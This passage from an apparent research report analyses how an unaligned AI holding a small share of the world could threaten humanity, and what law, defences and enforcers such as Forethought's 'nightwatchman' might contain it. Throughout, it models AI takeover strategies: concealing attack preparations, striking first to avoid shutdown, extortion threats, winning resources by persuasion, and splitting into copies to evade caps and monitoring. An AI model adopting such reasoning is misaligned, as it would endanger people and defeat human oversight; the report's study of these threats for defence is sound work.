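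The Institut de Droit International (2025), a learned society of international lawyers, adopted a resolution on preventing environmental harm in areas beyond national jurisdiction. It gives "risk" the same broad meaning as the 2001 articles. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids states to claim stars or planets as territory but doesn't clearly stop them from using up the resources there, so the race among Hanson's settlers wouldn't clearly violate it.

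The 2001 articles mostly don't cover polluted information, because its consequences are not physical. The League of Nations produced a treaty in 1936 against false broadcasts likely to damage international understanding, but the United States never joined and several Western governments left in the 1980s. In 2015, UN experts agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let others use computers in their territory for internationally wrongful acts. UNIDIR notes that the experts explained in 2021 that "knowingly" means a state is aware of such an act or has been notified of it in good faith, and that they did not require states to monitor everything. Filling the web with low-quality articles is probably not a wrongful act, so the norm would not apply to it.

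The articles also do not cover suffering minds, since nothing crosses the border. But some duties are *erga omnes*, meaning that each state owes them to all the others. A state that has suffered nothing can demand that a violator stop, although it cannot claim compensation for itself. In 2019 the Gambia used a similar principle to sue Myanmar under the Genocide Convention over its treatment of the Rohingya, a persecuted minority. Such principles answer the objection that distant people have no standing to complain. However, states would first have to agree that digital minds are protected, and no treaty protects them. In July 2026 the International Law Commission (2026) took up the wider question of how to identify duties owed to everyone.

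### An AI that answers to no state

All these rules apply to states. Only states can be parties to cases before the International Court of Justice, so a country harmed by an AI would have to bring its case against a government that had failed to control it. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, warned that it may be impossible to link some harmful AI systems to any jurisdiction. Even where the link is clear, a government that did everything it reasonably could and still lost control of an AI may have met its duty of due diligence, which would leave its neighbours with no state to sue.

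Space law reaches further, because it makes states responsible for what their companies do in orbit. It is less clear how that rule would apply to an AI that mined an asteroid and built its own machines there. The Liability Convention counts a spacecraft's parts as space objects, but its drafters did not consider machines built in space by earlier machines. Holding a government on Earth liable would also not give it any power over the AI.

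Lawyers have recently begun applying the doctrine to AI in more ordinary settings. Coco and Dias (2023), in *Handle with Care*, examined states' due diligence duties when they use AI. Just Security, a law and policy site, says more cautiously that states "arguably" owe a duty of care when they let companies develop or use AI agents on their territory. A 2025 preprint, *Extraterritorial Environmental Accountability of AI Data Centers*, uses data on 247 AI projects to estimate environmental spillovers across borders and connects them with the rules on transboundary harm. This is the most conventional of the three applications, and it closely resembles the Trail smelter dispute.

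Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that research on responsible AI has concentrated on preventing harm and neglected who should pay for it afterwards. Tran expects cross-border damage to become more frequent and severe because companies build and deploy AI through global supply chains. Marques (2026), in *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace*, adds that opaque models make causation harder to prove. In the Trail Smelter case, scientists could follow the gas with a balloon, but an investigator who finds that an AI system shut down a hospital may be unable to determine why it did so or whether anyone could have foreseen it.

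It is unsettled whether due diligence applies this far. Japan and Germany have accepted it as binding in cyberspace, while Britain, Israel and New Zealand have doubted that it is yet a binding rule there. The International Law Commission began a general study of the subject in 2025. In *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law*, Oyarzábal (2026), a member of the Commission, told colleagues they need to decide whether the duty is based on territory or applies to states' conduct more generally. Oyarzábal also warned against simply copying environmental law into other fields, and recalled that another group of lawyers had abandoned a similar study for lack of a workable method.

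The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention requires its members to manage AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but contains no general no-harm rule between states. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* describes a June 2026 UN report that likewise bases governments' duties over AI on human rights. No government appears to have brought a formal claim of transboundary harm over another country's AI.

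### Would Trail have worked for permanent damage?

The smoke did stop doing harm, and the arbitrators found no damage in Washington State between October 1937 and October 1940. According to EBSCO, the dispute formally ended in 1950, when the United States returned $8,828.19 of unused compensation. The final award was not the only cause of the improvement, since the company had been capturing sulphur since 1931. But without the pressure from Washington, the company would have had much less reason to do so.

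The case was also easy because there was a single polluter, the two governments were friendly, and Canada had agreed by treaty to accept the result. Canada had its own reason to want a no-harm rule, because smoke from Detroit factories blew into Ontario. An AI that needs neither crops nor clean air would not have that reason.

The final award came 15 years after Stroh's complaint. Within that time, a small owner that doubled its energy use every year could heat the planet as much as a doubling of carbon dioxide would, and the rabbit virus reached the Australian mainland in about a week. Modern duties to assess and consult before acting improve on the law of 1926, when Stroh could complain only after the damage had begun, but they help only if the owner admits the danger or someone else discovers it beforehand.

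Even in the Trail case, the arbitrators dealt only with harm that the United States could prove. The smelter kept dumping slag in the Columbia River until 1995, nearly 10 million tons in all. Metals from the slag were still in the riverbed in 2012, when a federal judge in Washington State held the company liable for that pollution under American law, 71 years after the final award.

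## Can an unaligned AI with a small share cause a global catastrophe?

If an unaligned AI that owned 1% of the world could carry out a deliberate attack on humanity, no contract or lawsuit would protect the humans who owned the other 99%, because the attack might destroy their towns and courts. A judge could still hold the Trail smelter's owner liable after 71 years because its slag had not destroyed Washington State's towns and courts.

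### The case that humanity would survive

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence if AI systems that work for humans greatly outweigh it. He gives the example of North Korea, which has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs. With its present weapons, it might have ruled the world 200 years ago, but today it is a pariah that ranks 178th in output per person. Barak concludes that the damage a hostile actor can do depends on its strength relative to everyone else's.

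Barak imagines measuring intelligence in units of computing power, which people can use for attack, defence or ordinary business. Police forces and armies now outspend criminals, terrorists and rogue states. AI would make each unit more effective on both sides. It might help attackers more, but he sees no reason for their advantage to be infinite, so a large enough lead in computing power for the defenders should preserve the present balance.

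Barak also expects larger harms to be harder to cause. He writes that killing a thousand people in one attack is much harder than killing the same number in a series of small ones, and that killing everyone would be extremely hard. One commenter doubted that history supports this, since terrorists may see little benefit in killing more people. Barak accepts that a superintelligence with no rivals could doom humanity, and that one outmatched by its rivals could still do massive harm.

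### Fifty attackers and five thousand defenders

As a counterexample, the same commenter guessed that about 50 experts bent on doing as much damage as possible could in principle make mirror bacteria, and that releasing the bacteria would probably kill most people. Barak, who said he was no biologist, answered that 5,000 experts trying to foresee and prevent such attacks would have a good chance against 50. The commenter thought it could plausibly take more than 5,000 just to keep the death toll below 30%. Another participant expected mirror bacteria to be too hard to make and, in the end, possible to counter.

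These numbers are guesses, but they show that the two disagree more about how burdensome a defence would be than about whether one exists. The commenter thought defence might not be at much of a disadvantage once technology matured, though it might require everyone to live in the equivalent of a high-security laboratory.

They also disagreed about how much harder it is to kill nearly everyone than to kill most people. Barak thought killing 99% might be ten times as hard as killing 90%, while the commenter thought it was about twice as hard. An attacker may not need to kill that many people, because destroying other people's resources raises its own share of what is left. If an AI owns 0.1% of the world and destroys 99.95% of everything else, the others keep about 0.05% of the original total. The AI then owns two thirds of what remains. An AI that started with 1% would own about half of what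 remained after destroying 99% of the rest. Both examples assume that the AI's own holdings survive the attack and any retaliation.

### How small must the attacker be?

The *offence–defence balance* is how many units of resources a defender needs to stop each unit an attacker uses. A simple model developed for this report relates this balance to the attacker's share of the world.

Let s be the attacker's share, all of which it spends on the attack. Everyone else holds 1 − s and spends a fraction f of that on defence. If each unit of attack takes k units of defence to stop, the defenders need ks and have f(1 − s). They can contain the attacker only if

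s ≤ f / (k + f)

The table gives the largest share that the defenders can contain.

| Defence needed per unit of attack (k) | Defenders spend 1% | Defenders spend 10% | Defenders spend everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 50% | 91% |
| 1 | 0.99% | 9.1% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.10% | 0.99% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.10% | 0.99% |

If defence takes 100 times the resources of attack (k = 100), the owners of 99% of the world cannot contain an owner with 1% even by using everything they have, because they would need 100% of the world's resources and have only 99%. If they devote a more realistic 1% of their resources to defence, they cannot contain an owner with more than about 0.01%. The world spent about 2.5% of its output on armed forces in 2024. If humans devoted that fraction of their resources to defence against an owner with 1%, they would succeed only if k were below about 2.5.

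When k is below 1, defence takes fewer resources than attack, so a modest effort contains a fairly large rival. Software updates can work this way, because an update written once protects every machine that installs it. At k = 0.1, devoting 1% of resources to defence is enough to contain an owner with 9% of the world.

The guess about biologists is that k, the number of defenders needed per attacker, is 100 or more. Against only 50 attackers, the world could easily supply 5,000 defenders, or even 50,000. Defense becomes much harder when an attacker's expertise grows in proportion to the resources it owns. Suppose the world's computers could run a million AI biologists. An owner with 1% of the computers could run 10,000, and at k = 100 the defenders would need a million, more than the remaining computers could run.

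The model assumes that the AI spends all its resources on the attack. This overstates the danger, since an AI that also had to keep factories and power stations running could spend less. The model also assumes that the defenders see the attack coming and put their resources in the right place, which understates the danger.

### One weak spot is enough

Defenders often rely on several imperfect layers of defence. If three layers each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, only one attack in 1,000 gets through. But this works only if the attacker has to pass through every layer. In 2025 some AI safety researchers argued for what they called the single domain theorem. It holds that strong defences in every other domain are useless if an attacker can win in one domain, such as hacking or biology, and that win is enough for a takeover.

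The theorem is true almost by definition, and the dispute is over whether such a domain exists. In the threshold model, having many domains helps an attacker even when each one is defensible. Suppose there are five domains, each with k = 2, and the AI can secretly put all its resources into any one of them. The defenders must prepare for the full attack in all five, so they need 10 units for each unit the AI holds. If they spend 1% of their resources, the largest share they can contain falls from 0.5% to 0.1%. If they could see which attack the AI was preparing and shift their resources in time, the limit would return to 0.5%.

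Barak considers detecting attacks more important than preventing them, and repeats a former colleague's remark that burglars avoid a house because of its alarm, not its lock. An attacker has to stay hidden at every step. If each of a plan's 50 steps has a 5% chance of discovery, the chance of finishing unnoticed is about 8%. An unaligned AI could improve its odds by doing most of the work inside its own holding, where outsiders cannot look.

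Surprise matters as much as secrecy. A commenter on *The strategy-stealing assumption* compared Christiano's argument to a duel in which one cowboy plans to copy the other's strategy, which is to shoot first. By the time the copier notices, he is dying. Another reader replied that Christiano claims only that if the AI has a good strategy, humans have an equally good one, not that they should wait and copy the AI's. In the duel, the humans' strategy would also be to shoot first. But they would have to know that they were in a duel, and an AI that owned 1% of the world would have a strong reason to hide that.

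### Does technology favour the small attacker?

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Humanity has so far drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. As an example, Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a few everyday materials. Few people want to destroy a city, but among billions of people there would be enough who do to destroy many cities.

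Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from committing crimes that almost everyone opposes, no world authority can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary widely. A few people, the *apocalyptic residual*, would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade.

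The danger depends on how easy an attack is and how much damage it does. If five moderately skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year, most cities would probably escape destruction, and Bostrom thinks the world might not count as vulnerable. If the same five people could make a disease in that time that would kill billions, civilisation would probably not last more than a few years without new protections.

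Powerful actors with ordinary motives can also be dangerous. In another of Bostrom's cases, the side that strikes first in a nuclear war survives almost unharmed and the other is destroyed. Each side might then attack out of fear alone. An AI that expected humans to shut it down could have the same reason to strike first.

An unaligned AI also need not belong to the apocalyptic residual to cause a catastrophe. People who spread a deadly disease risk dying of it, but an AI could spread one with little harm to itself if its machines kept running. Bostrom's hypothesis concerns human motives, and the danger it describes would be greater if some actors were immune to the weapons they used.

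Bostrom regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Hanson, in his blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive. He lists guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking and financial crashes, and writes that nobody has shown him data with a rising trend for any of them. This is a fair reason to doubt that the world is already becoming more vulnerable, but it is weaker evidence about future inventions, since one that devastates civilization by default could appear without any trend beforehand.

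Barak rejects the hypothesis outright. If aligned AI systems dominate, he expects them to discover each dangerous technology first, leaving time to prepare. He also thinks Bostrom underestimated governments, which confined whole populations to their homes during the COVID-19 pandemic. But Bostrom's claim concerns a world where governments have little power to prevent disasters. Evidence that they can gain such power in an emergency suggests that the world could escape its vulnerability, but doesn't show that it isn't vulnerable.

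The lead time Barak counts on is also uncertain. A reader pointed out that a large asteroid hitting the Earth in 1825 would have killed people who had no way to stop it, though a richer civilisation could have deflected it. The reader worried that AI might bring many dangerous technologies within a few years. If ten arrived and defenders had an independent 90% chance of handling each, they would have only about a 35% chance of handling all ten. The only defence against some dangers, such as vacuum decay, is to keep anyone from triggering them.

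### Strategies that humans cannot copy

Several of Christiano's exceptions to his own assumption involve advantages that an AI would keep even against a richer and equally intelligent opponent. One is that humans are fragile. They need air, food and water, and they live all over the planet, while an AI needs chips and electricity and can move to where those are safest. If a sealed place to live cost $10,000 per person, protecting 8 billion people would cost $80 trillion, about two thirds of annual world output. The AI would have no comparable expense. Humans could retaliate against its machines, but that would not undo the deaths it had already caused.

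An unaligned AI could also gain resources by persuading people. In the experiments on persuasion, chatbots shifted political opinions by many points in a single conversation. An AI that could do the same with investors or officials could win over members of the majority instead of having to beat it. In the comments under his essay, Christiano said he was particularly concerned about people giving their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time. Every such gift would increase s. Wei Dai added that humans may fail to copy a complex or subtle strategy because they do not understand it, even with an AI to help them.

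Recklessness is a third advantage. Suppose a technology has a 10% chance of destroying everything and a 90% chance of tripling its developer's share of the world. An AI with a 1% share would take the gamble, because its expected share would rise to 0.9 × 3% = 2.7%. Humans with 99% could gain at most one more percentage point, so their expected share would be at most 0.9 × 100% = 90%, which is worse than doing nothing. A small owner therefore has good reason to take a risk that a large owner should refuse, even if both are rational and care equally about what they own.

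Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, described further handicaps for defensive AI in a 2022 introduction to the subject. AI systems that have escaped human control can steal, lie to people and institutions, and cause wars, pandemics and blackouts. They also don't have to coordinate many people who want different things. A defensive AI that obeys the law cannot break into computers on suspicion, and its authority usually ends at a national border.

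Despite these handicaps, lawful defenders have advantages. They can raise taxes, call on the police and ask the public for help, and they don't need to hide, whereas a thief risks exposure with every theft. The list of crimes an AI could commit therefore doesn't by itself show that k is large, though it suggests that an AI that legally owns 1% might control more than that.

### Half the world, or nothing

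Threats are harder to copy than investments. Suppose a faction that controls 1% of the world threatens to destroy everything unless it receives half. If everyone else gives in, they keep 50% of the world. If they refuse, and the faction carries out its threat with probability p, they keep 99% × (1 − p) on average. In a single encounter, giving in is better only if p is above 49.5%.

The majority cannot answer with the same threat, because a threat to destroy everything is more believable the less its maker owns. If the majority vowed to destroy the world unless the faction handed over its 1%, it would be risking its own 99% to gain 1%, and nobody would believe it.

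Giving in to a threat also invites more threats. A second faction could demand half of what the humans had left, then a third faction could do the same, and after five such concessions the humans would hold about 3% of the world.

The best-known reply is to refuse every threat and make sure everyone knows it. A faction that carries out its threat destroys its own 1% as well, so it gains by threatening only if it expects humans to give in. If humans were certain never to give in, a calculating AI would have no reason to threaten them. Even if there were a 5% chance that the AI would carry out the threat anyway, refusing would leave humans with 94 units on average, compared with 50 for giving in.

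A policy of refusing to give in to threats works only if humans adopt it before the AI makes its threat and the AI believes they will stick to it. The AI could commit first, for example by building a device that would carry out the threat automatically. Governments change, and frightened voters might push a new one to give in. Refusal also does nothing to stop an actor who would rather see the world destroyed than keep only 1% of it, or one who sets off the device by mistake.

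How much the faction can destroy also matters. Under known physics, no small owner can destroy the whole world. A threat to kill a large number of people would be more believable. If refusing risked 20 units instead of 99, giving up 49 would make no sense, even if the faction were certain to carry out its threat. Smaller demands would be more tempting to accept, and the faction could keep making them.

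### Could the majority simply stop the minority?

Christiano expects that a large coalition of humans could prevent a minority's bad behaviour without copying it. The threshold model leaves this out, because in it the defenders wait for the attack. They could instead inspect the AI's holding, take away dangerous equipment or shut the AI down.

Stopping an attack early can take far fewer resources than surviving it. The commenter who thought 5,000 biologists might fail against 50 also thought American intelligence agencies might find it pretty easy to stop those 50 from making mirror bacteria, if they tried. If 200 investigators could find and arrest them, defence would take four people per attacker instead of at least 100.

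North Korea's history supports Barak's optimism about survival, but it also suggests that a majority can't always simply stop a minority. Vastly richer countries opposed its nuclear programme for decades with sanctions and negotiations, and it still tested its first bomb in 2006. They could have invaded, but its artillery can reach Seoul, the South Korean capital, and its missiles can now reach much further. The majority contained North Korea without disarming it. North Korea's rulers want to stay alive and in power, so other countries can deter them by threatening both. But an AI with copies in many places might have nothing that its enemies could threaten in the same way.

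Barak clarified in the comments that his claim applies to lopsided contests, such as the United States against North Korea, but not to the United States against Russia. A 99% to 1% split is lopsided in resources, but the comparison to North Korea fails if the 1% is hard to find, or if the majority hesitates until the AI has weapons that make attacking it too dangerous.

The majority would also have to trust its own AI systems, because people could hardly keep up with an AI attack unaided. A reader objected that AI systems are much more alike than people are. If the leading developers use similar training methods and one system is unaligned, the others may be unaligned for the same reason. Many of the AI systems in the 99% would then not defend it. Another participant agreed that people underestimate this factor, but thought that developers could make their systems' values meaningfully different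 by training them on synthetic data designed for the purpose.

### What the evidence from 2026 suggests

Computer security is the closest thing to a live test of the offence–defence balance. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, report that AI has found software flaws faster than they have been fixed since Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April. The number of flaws published in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to fix the flaws that Mythos had found. The rush to install fixes may have caused the outages that hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator in mid-November.

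Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is measurably changing how fast people find software flaws, which kinds they find and how they exploit them. Kovacs (2026) reported in SecurityWeek that the flaws AI finds are more likely to let an attacker run programs remotely on a victim's computer.

Attackers have exploited only a small minority of published flaws, so the total overstates the danger. But if that share stays the same while the total more than doubles, the number of exploited flaws will also more than double.

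For now, AI seems to have made finding flaws much easier for everyone and fixing them only a little easier, which raises k. This may change, because any one program has a limited number of flaws and a fix lasts once people install it. Defenders also had a head start because Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations first so that they could secure their software. Barak hopes defenders will get a similar head start with more dangerous technologies, but this one depended on one company's decision. These figures can't be used to estimate k for a pandemic, where defenders can't distribute a fix overnight as they can with software.

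Whether present AI systems could mount a catastrophic attack at all is a separate question. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thinks its precautions would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

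METR, a research group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviewed that argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

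If METR is right, the world is safe for now mainly because a hostile AI would be bad at attacking, and that protection weakens as models improve. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, though it sometimes misread complicated instructions and made poor choices on an open-ended research task. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, but the tasks were not hard enough to show the limit of its abilities.

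In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research. All these assessments cover models that run on computers their developer controls, where its staff can monitor them and switch them off. An AI with its own 1% of the world's computers could run where nobody else could monitor it or switch it off.

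## What rules could contain the harms that boundaries do not?

Fines and lawsuits come after the harm, and some harms leave nobody to sue. In a milder case, the Trail smelter had to cut its emissions before sunrise instead of waiting for an alarm. A rule against triggering vacuum decay would also have to act in advance, because no alarm could arrive before the expanding bubble did.

Distance makes rules hard to enforce even when the victims survive. Forethought imagines an aggressor that conquers an inhabited galaxy. Civilisations in nearby galaxies might take millions of years to find out and respond, and each would rather strengthen its own defences than fight a war on someone else's behalf. Forethought also cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with delays of up to about three months, the time a ship once took to sail from England to Australia. A radio message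 takes more than four years to reach the nearest star, about 17 times as long. Rules for such places therefore need an enforcer who is already there and can step in before the harm happens.

### A guard on every probe

*A nightwatchman on every probe*, published by Forethought in August 2026, proposes sending an enforcer to every star system that people settle. The title alludes to the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only enforces contracts, protects property and defends its people. Forethought's nightwatchman would be a superintelligent AI with a similarly narrow job. Every probe leaving the solar system would carry one, and it would stay powerful enough in the new colony to overcome any opponent. To do so, it might have to monitor industrial growth and check any new superintelligence that the colonists built. Any probe leaving the colony would also have to carry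 a copy. Forethought accepts that very slow probes, and probes that cannot copy themselves, could safely travel without one.

The idea had appeared in passing in July, in a supplement on space governance to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. The supplement suggested nightwatchmen as a way to keep colonists from seizing stars that belong to others. *AI 2040* describes how the United States and China could agree in 2029 to delay superintelligence until 2040 instead of racing to build it. The project presents this scenario as a recommendation, not a forecast. Forethought credits earlier versions of the nightwatchman idea to Avi Parrack, one of its former researchers, and to people at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford.

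Forethought's nightwatchman would prevent wasteful racing, acts that could destroy the universe, and astronomical amounts of suffering. To prevent racing, it would block launches that broke agreed limits. Hanson doubted that neighbours could police settlers who slipped ahead, because the effort of catching them grows so quickly with their lead. A nightwatchman would not need to catch settlers because it would already be on board when they left.

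The nightwatchman would guard against universe-destroying acts by looking for the equipment they require. The known ideas for triggering vacuum decay need machines far larger than a planet, which colonists could hardly hide from a guard in their own star system. The nightwatchman or a trusted delegate would also audit how colonists used their computers, to prevent mass suffering. Unlike rescuers light years away, it could watch programs as they ran, but it would still need a reliable test for suffering.

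The nightwatchman could also enforce contracts between people who chose to use it. For example, Earl, on Earth, might agree to run blissful digital minds if Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, runs copies of Earl. If Andy cheated, Earl could keep running the minds for two million years before he found out. A nightwatchman in Andromeda could hold Andy to the deal from the start. Forethought suggests, more tentatively, that nightwatchmen might collect taxes for projects that benefit everyone, such as defence against aliens.

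Legitimate authorities could update the rules, for example after a vote to ban something new or the discovery of a new way to destroy the universe. Updates would be slow, because collecting votes from across the Milky Way and announcing the result could take 200,000 years. A colony that discovered a new danger on its own could exploit it before any warning reached the local nightwatchman. Forethought does not expect such warnings to be needed, because scientists would probably learn which disasters are possible before anyone left the solar system. It suggests delaying departure partly to give them time to do so.

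### When could the guards switch off?

Forethought suggests that nightwatchmen could shut themselves down once settlers have reached every star they can and the expansion of the universe has carried the galaxies out of one another's reach. Vacuum decay could then no longer spread from one galaxy to another, except within clusters, which gravity holds together. On some theories of cosmology, most lives will come after that time, so only a small fraction of people would ever live under surveillance.

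For suffering, this argument supports the opposite conclusion. A mind tormented in an isolated galaxy suffers as much as it would anywhere else. If most minds will exist after the nightwatchmen shut down, most possible victims will have no protection. Forethought concedes that an expiry date would not prevent mass suffering.

### How often could a guard fail?

Forethought asks for "100% reliability", meaning that the expected number of failures, across all civilisations and all of the future, should be well below one. It describes billions of galaxies with millions of star systems each, or at least a million billion systems in total. If settlers in one system in a thousand ever tried to destroy the universe, nightwatchmen would face a trillion attempts. Keeping the expected number of successes to 0.01 would require each attempt to have at most a one in 100 trillion chance of succeeding.

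The standard could be far lower for rules against suffering, because a failure in one system leaves the others unharmed. Forethought would enforce some rules more strictly than others, and would tolerate a few people avoiding their galactic taxes.

A fault shared by all nightwatchmen would be much worse than a single failure. Suppose each design has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw. If all colonies use one design, there is a 1% chance that every colony is unprotected. If ten groups of colonies use ten independent designs, the chance that at least one group is unprotected rises to 9.6%, and one unprotected group may be enough to allow vacuum decay. Variety is better against suffering, because the average share of unprotected colonies is still 1% but there is almost no chance that all of them are unprotected at once.

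Putting two independently designed guards in each colony would cut the risk of a complete failure to 0.01%, since a plot would have to get past both. But either guard might abuse its power, and colonists would be safer only if each guard could stop the other.

### Caps, neighbours and other ways to stay safe

Jordan Stone returned to the problem in February 2026 and argued that a settled galaxy would be dangerous because it would have very many powerful actors who differ from one another. Changing any one of these three features (number, power or diversity) would reduce the risk. The table compares the resulting options with the nightwatchman.

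| Rule | Racing for stars | Universe-destroying acts | Hostile probes | Suffering minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightwatchman in every system | Blocks it at launch | Blocks them | Blocks them at launch | Blocks it if the test works |
| Cap on what each owner may hold | Reduces the prize | Blocks those that need vast resources | Little effect | Limits the amount per owner |
| Neighbours who punish anyone over the cap | Same, while most cooperate | Same, while most cooperate | Little effect | Little effect |
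| The same AI in every system | Depends on its design | Depends on its design | Depends on its design | Depends on its design |
| No independent settlers | Ends it | Leaves only those from home | Leaves only those from home | Leaves only that at home |

A cap would keep every owner below the amount of resources needed to cause a galaxy-wide disaster. One enforcer would be allowed more, so that it could defeat anyone who broke the limit. Owners could otherwise live as they liked, which makes a cap less intrusive than a guard in every system. However, owners could get around it by pooling resources. If a disaster took the resources of a million stars and the cap were 1,000 stars, a thousand owners at the cap could cause it together. Stone expects the enforcer to need to oversee communication between civilisations and draw their borders, and worries that this conflicts deeply with free will.

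Lowering the cap to one star would force a million owners to conspire, which would be much harder to hide. But it would allow up to 100 billion owners in the Milky Way alone, and any of them might release a self-replicating probe, which takes few resources. An AI could evade either cap more easily than people could. One that held a billion stars could split into a million copies with 1,000 each, and the copies would not have to persuade one another to conspire.

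Stone also considered leaving enforcement to neighbours, who would unite against anyone who exceeded the cap. Nobody would hold overwhelming power, and the owners would share an interest in stopping any one of them from dominating. But a few civilisations might decide the limit was foolish and pool their resources, and Stone thinks this would probably happen often among billions of civilisations. Each neighbour would also be tempted to leave the fighting to the others, as in Forethought's example of the conquered galaxy.

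A gentler version would build monitors into every civilisation's equipment. They would delete any data unrelated to the danger, and raise an alarm instead of using force. Civilisations would give up much less privacy this way. It could work against a machine that takes centuries to build, provided that someone nearby was willing and able to act on the alarm.

Sending the same AI to every star system would remove the differences between settlers and most of their self-government. No system would trigger a disaster if the shared design were sound, but nearly all of them might if it had a flaw that could lead to one. A central settlement could send out corrections, but anyone who captured it could send out their own instructions.

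The remaining option is to have no independent settlers. Machines could harvest distant stars and use the energy for purposes chosen at home, or people could live in virtual worlds from which they could not affect anything outside. Stone is more hopeful about virtual worlds than about staying in the solar system forever. Staying would waste most of what the universe offers and, if aliens exist, might also leave them to make the rules.

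None of these options would do much about polluted information. Stone worries about ideas so contagious and harmful that they could topple civilisations, and suggests separating populations so that they cannot communicate. But that would also stop them from warning each other about any other danger.

### Who would check the enforcer?

A guard that nobody in a star system can overpower effectively owns the system, whoever holds legal title. If every system had such a guard, a single design would control the whole settled universe.

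Forethought replies that the guard could have a mandate too narrow to abuse. It expects that people will eventually be able to build AI systems with precisely specified tasks and prove them secure, so that a nightwatchman would stop the three prohibited kinds of act and leave colonists to govern themselves in everything else. It does not think anyone should trust a present-day government with such powers, since a government can also use tools for catching terrorists to catch dissidents. If nobody can guarantee that the nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code, Forethought would probably oppose the idea.

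That condition is harder to meet for some rules than for others. A proof can show that a program does what its specification requires, but not that the specification captures what people meant. Engineers could probably specify limits on launches and forbidden machines in physical terms, but "astronomical suffering" is much harder to specify. According to a comment under the announcement of *AI 2040*, the supplement accepts that a superintelligence may need to think hard to define torture and slavery precisely. One of the scenario's writers replied that AI systems might become competent enough to solve nearly all such problems, but that getting them to that point may be very difficult. A guard that had to interpret "suffering" for itself would no longer be narrow. Dropping the rule against astronomical suffering would make the guard easier to trust, but would leave tormented minds without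 help.

Locking in the rules too early is a separate danger, because a guard that enforces property rights also preserves whatever division of property it starts with. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that the scenario lets people sell their claims to space, so whoever was rich when superintelligence arrived could acquire thousands of galaxies and keep them forever. The supplement considers making people wait before they can sell, and releasing resources a tenth at a time, with the second stage after a century and the third after a millennium. The critic would go further and forbid sales, citing post-Soviet Russia, where ordinary people sold their shares in state companies cheaply and a few buyers gained control. A reader replied that people could cheat later rounds by copying themselves, which would work equally well in votes on a nightwatchman's rules.

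*Liberalism Forever* (2026) rejects the idea that the far future needs radically new institutions. It compares longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, with Karl Marx, who correctly identified harmful trends in early industrial societies but wrongly predicted that they would lead to crisis. Markets and democratic governments steered industrial countries away from the worst outcomes. This is a good argument against fixing detailed rules about wealth or culture, because voters can correct mistakes there. It is weaker against a ban on triggering vacuum decay, because nobody would survive to learn from the mistake.

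### Would an unaligned AI let the guard in?

A paperclip maker would have reason to want a rule against vacuum decay, which would destroy its paperclips, and a rule against racing for the stars, which would burn material it could have used to make more. It would gain most if the rules also bound humans. A ban on suffering would offer it nothing and might make its computing less efficient. Locusts, and anyone who would rather destroy the world than keep a small share of it, would have no reason to accept even the rules against racing and vacuum decay.

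Even an AI that only wanted to make paperclips might refuse a guard built by humans, because once inside, the guard could seize everything the AI owned. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each side already does better by attacking. Both sides might accept a guard they had designed and checked together.

They could also make themselves easier to attack. *Tom Davidson's Shortform* discusses an arrangement of this kind among states, in which countries that supply the United States with chips could demand kill switches on American data centres and use them if the United States cut off their access to advanced AI. An AI could similarly place its computers where humans could destroy them, in exchange for the power to destroy some of theirs. This would deter only an AI that wants to survive.

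AIs might also end up inspecting humans. *On Owning Galaxies* considers whether many unaligned AIs would uphold rules among themselves, as countries do because settling disputes by law often takes fewer resources than war. But the paper argues that it would be absurd for humans to trust a vastly superhuman AI to respect their ideas of property and contract. Humans in such a world might have to live under rules the AIs wrote.

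Refusing inspection would be suspicious but would not prove guilt. Suppose one AI owner in ten is planning something catastrophic, and that 90% of those owners and 30% of the harmless ones refuse inspection. Then 25% of the owners who refuse are planning a catastrophe. That is enough to justify watching them all closely, but if they were all attacked, three in four of the targets would be harmless.

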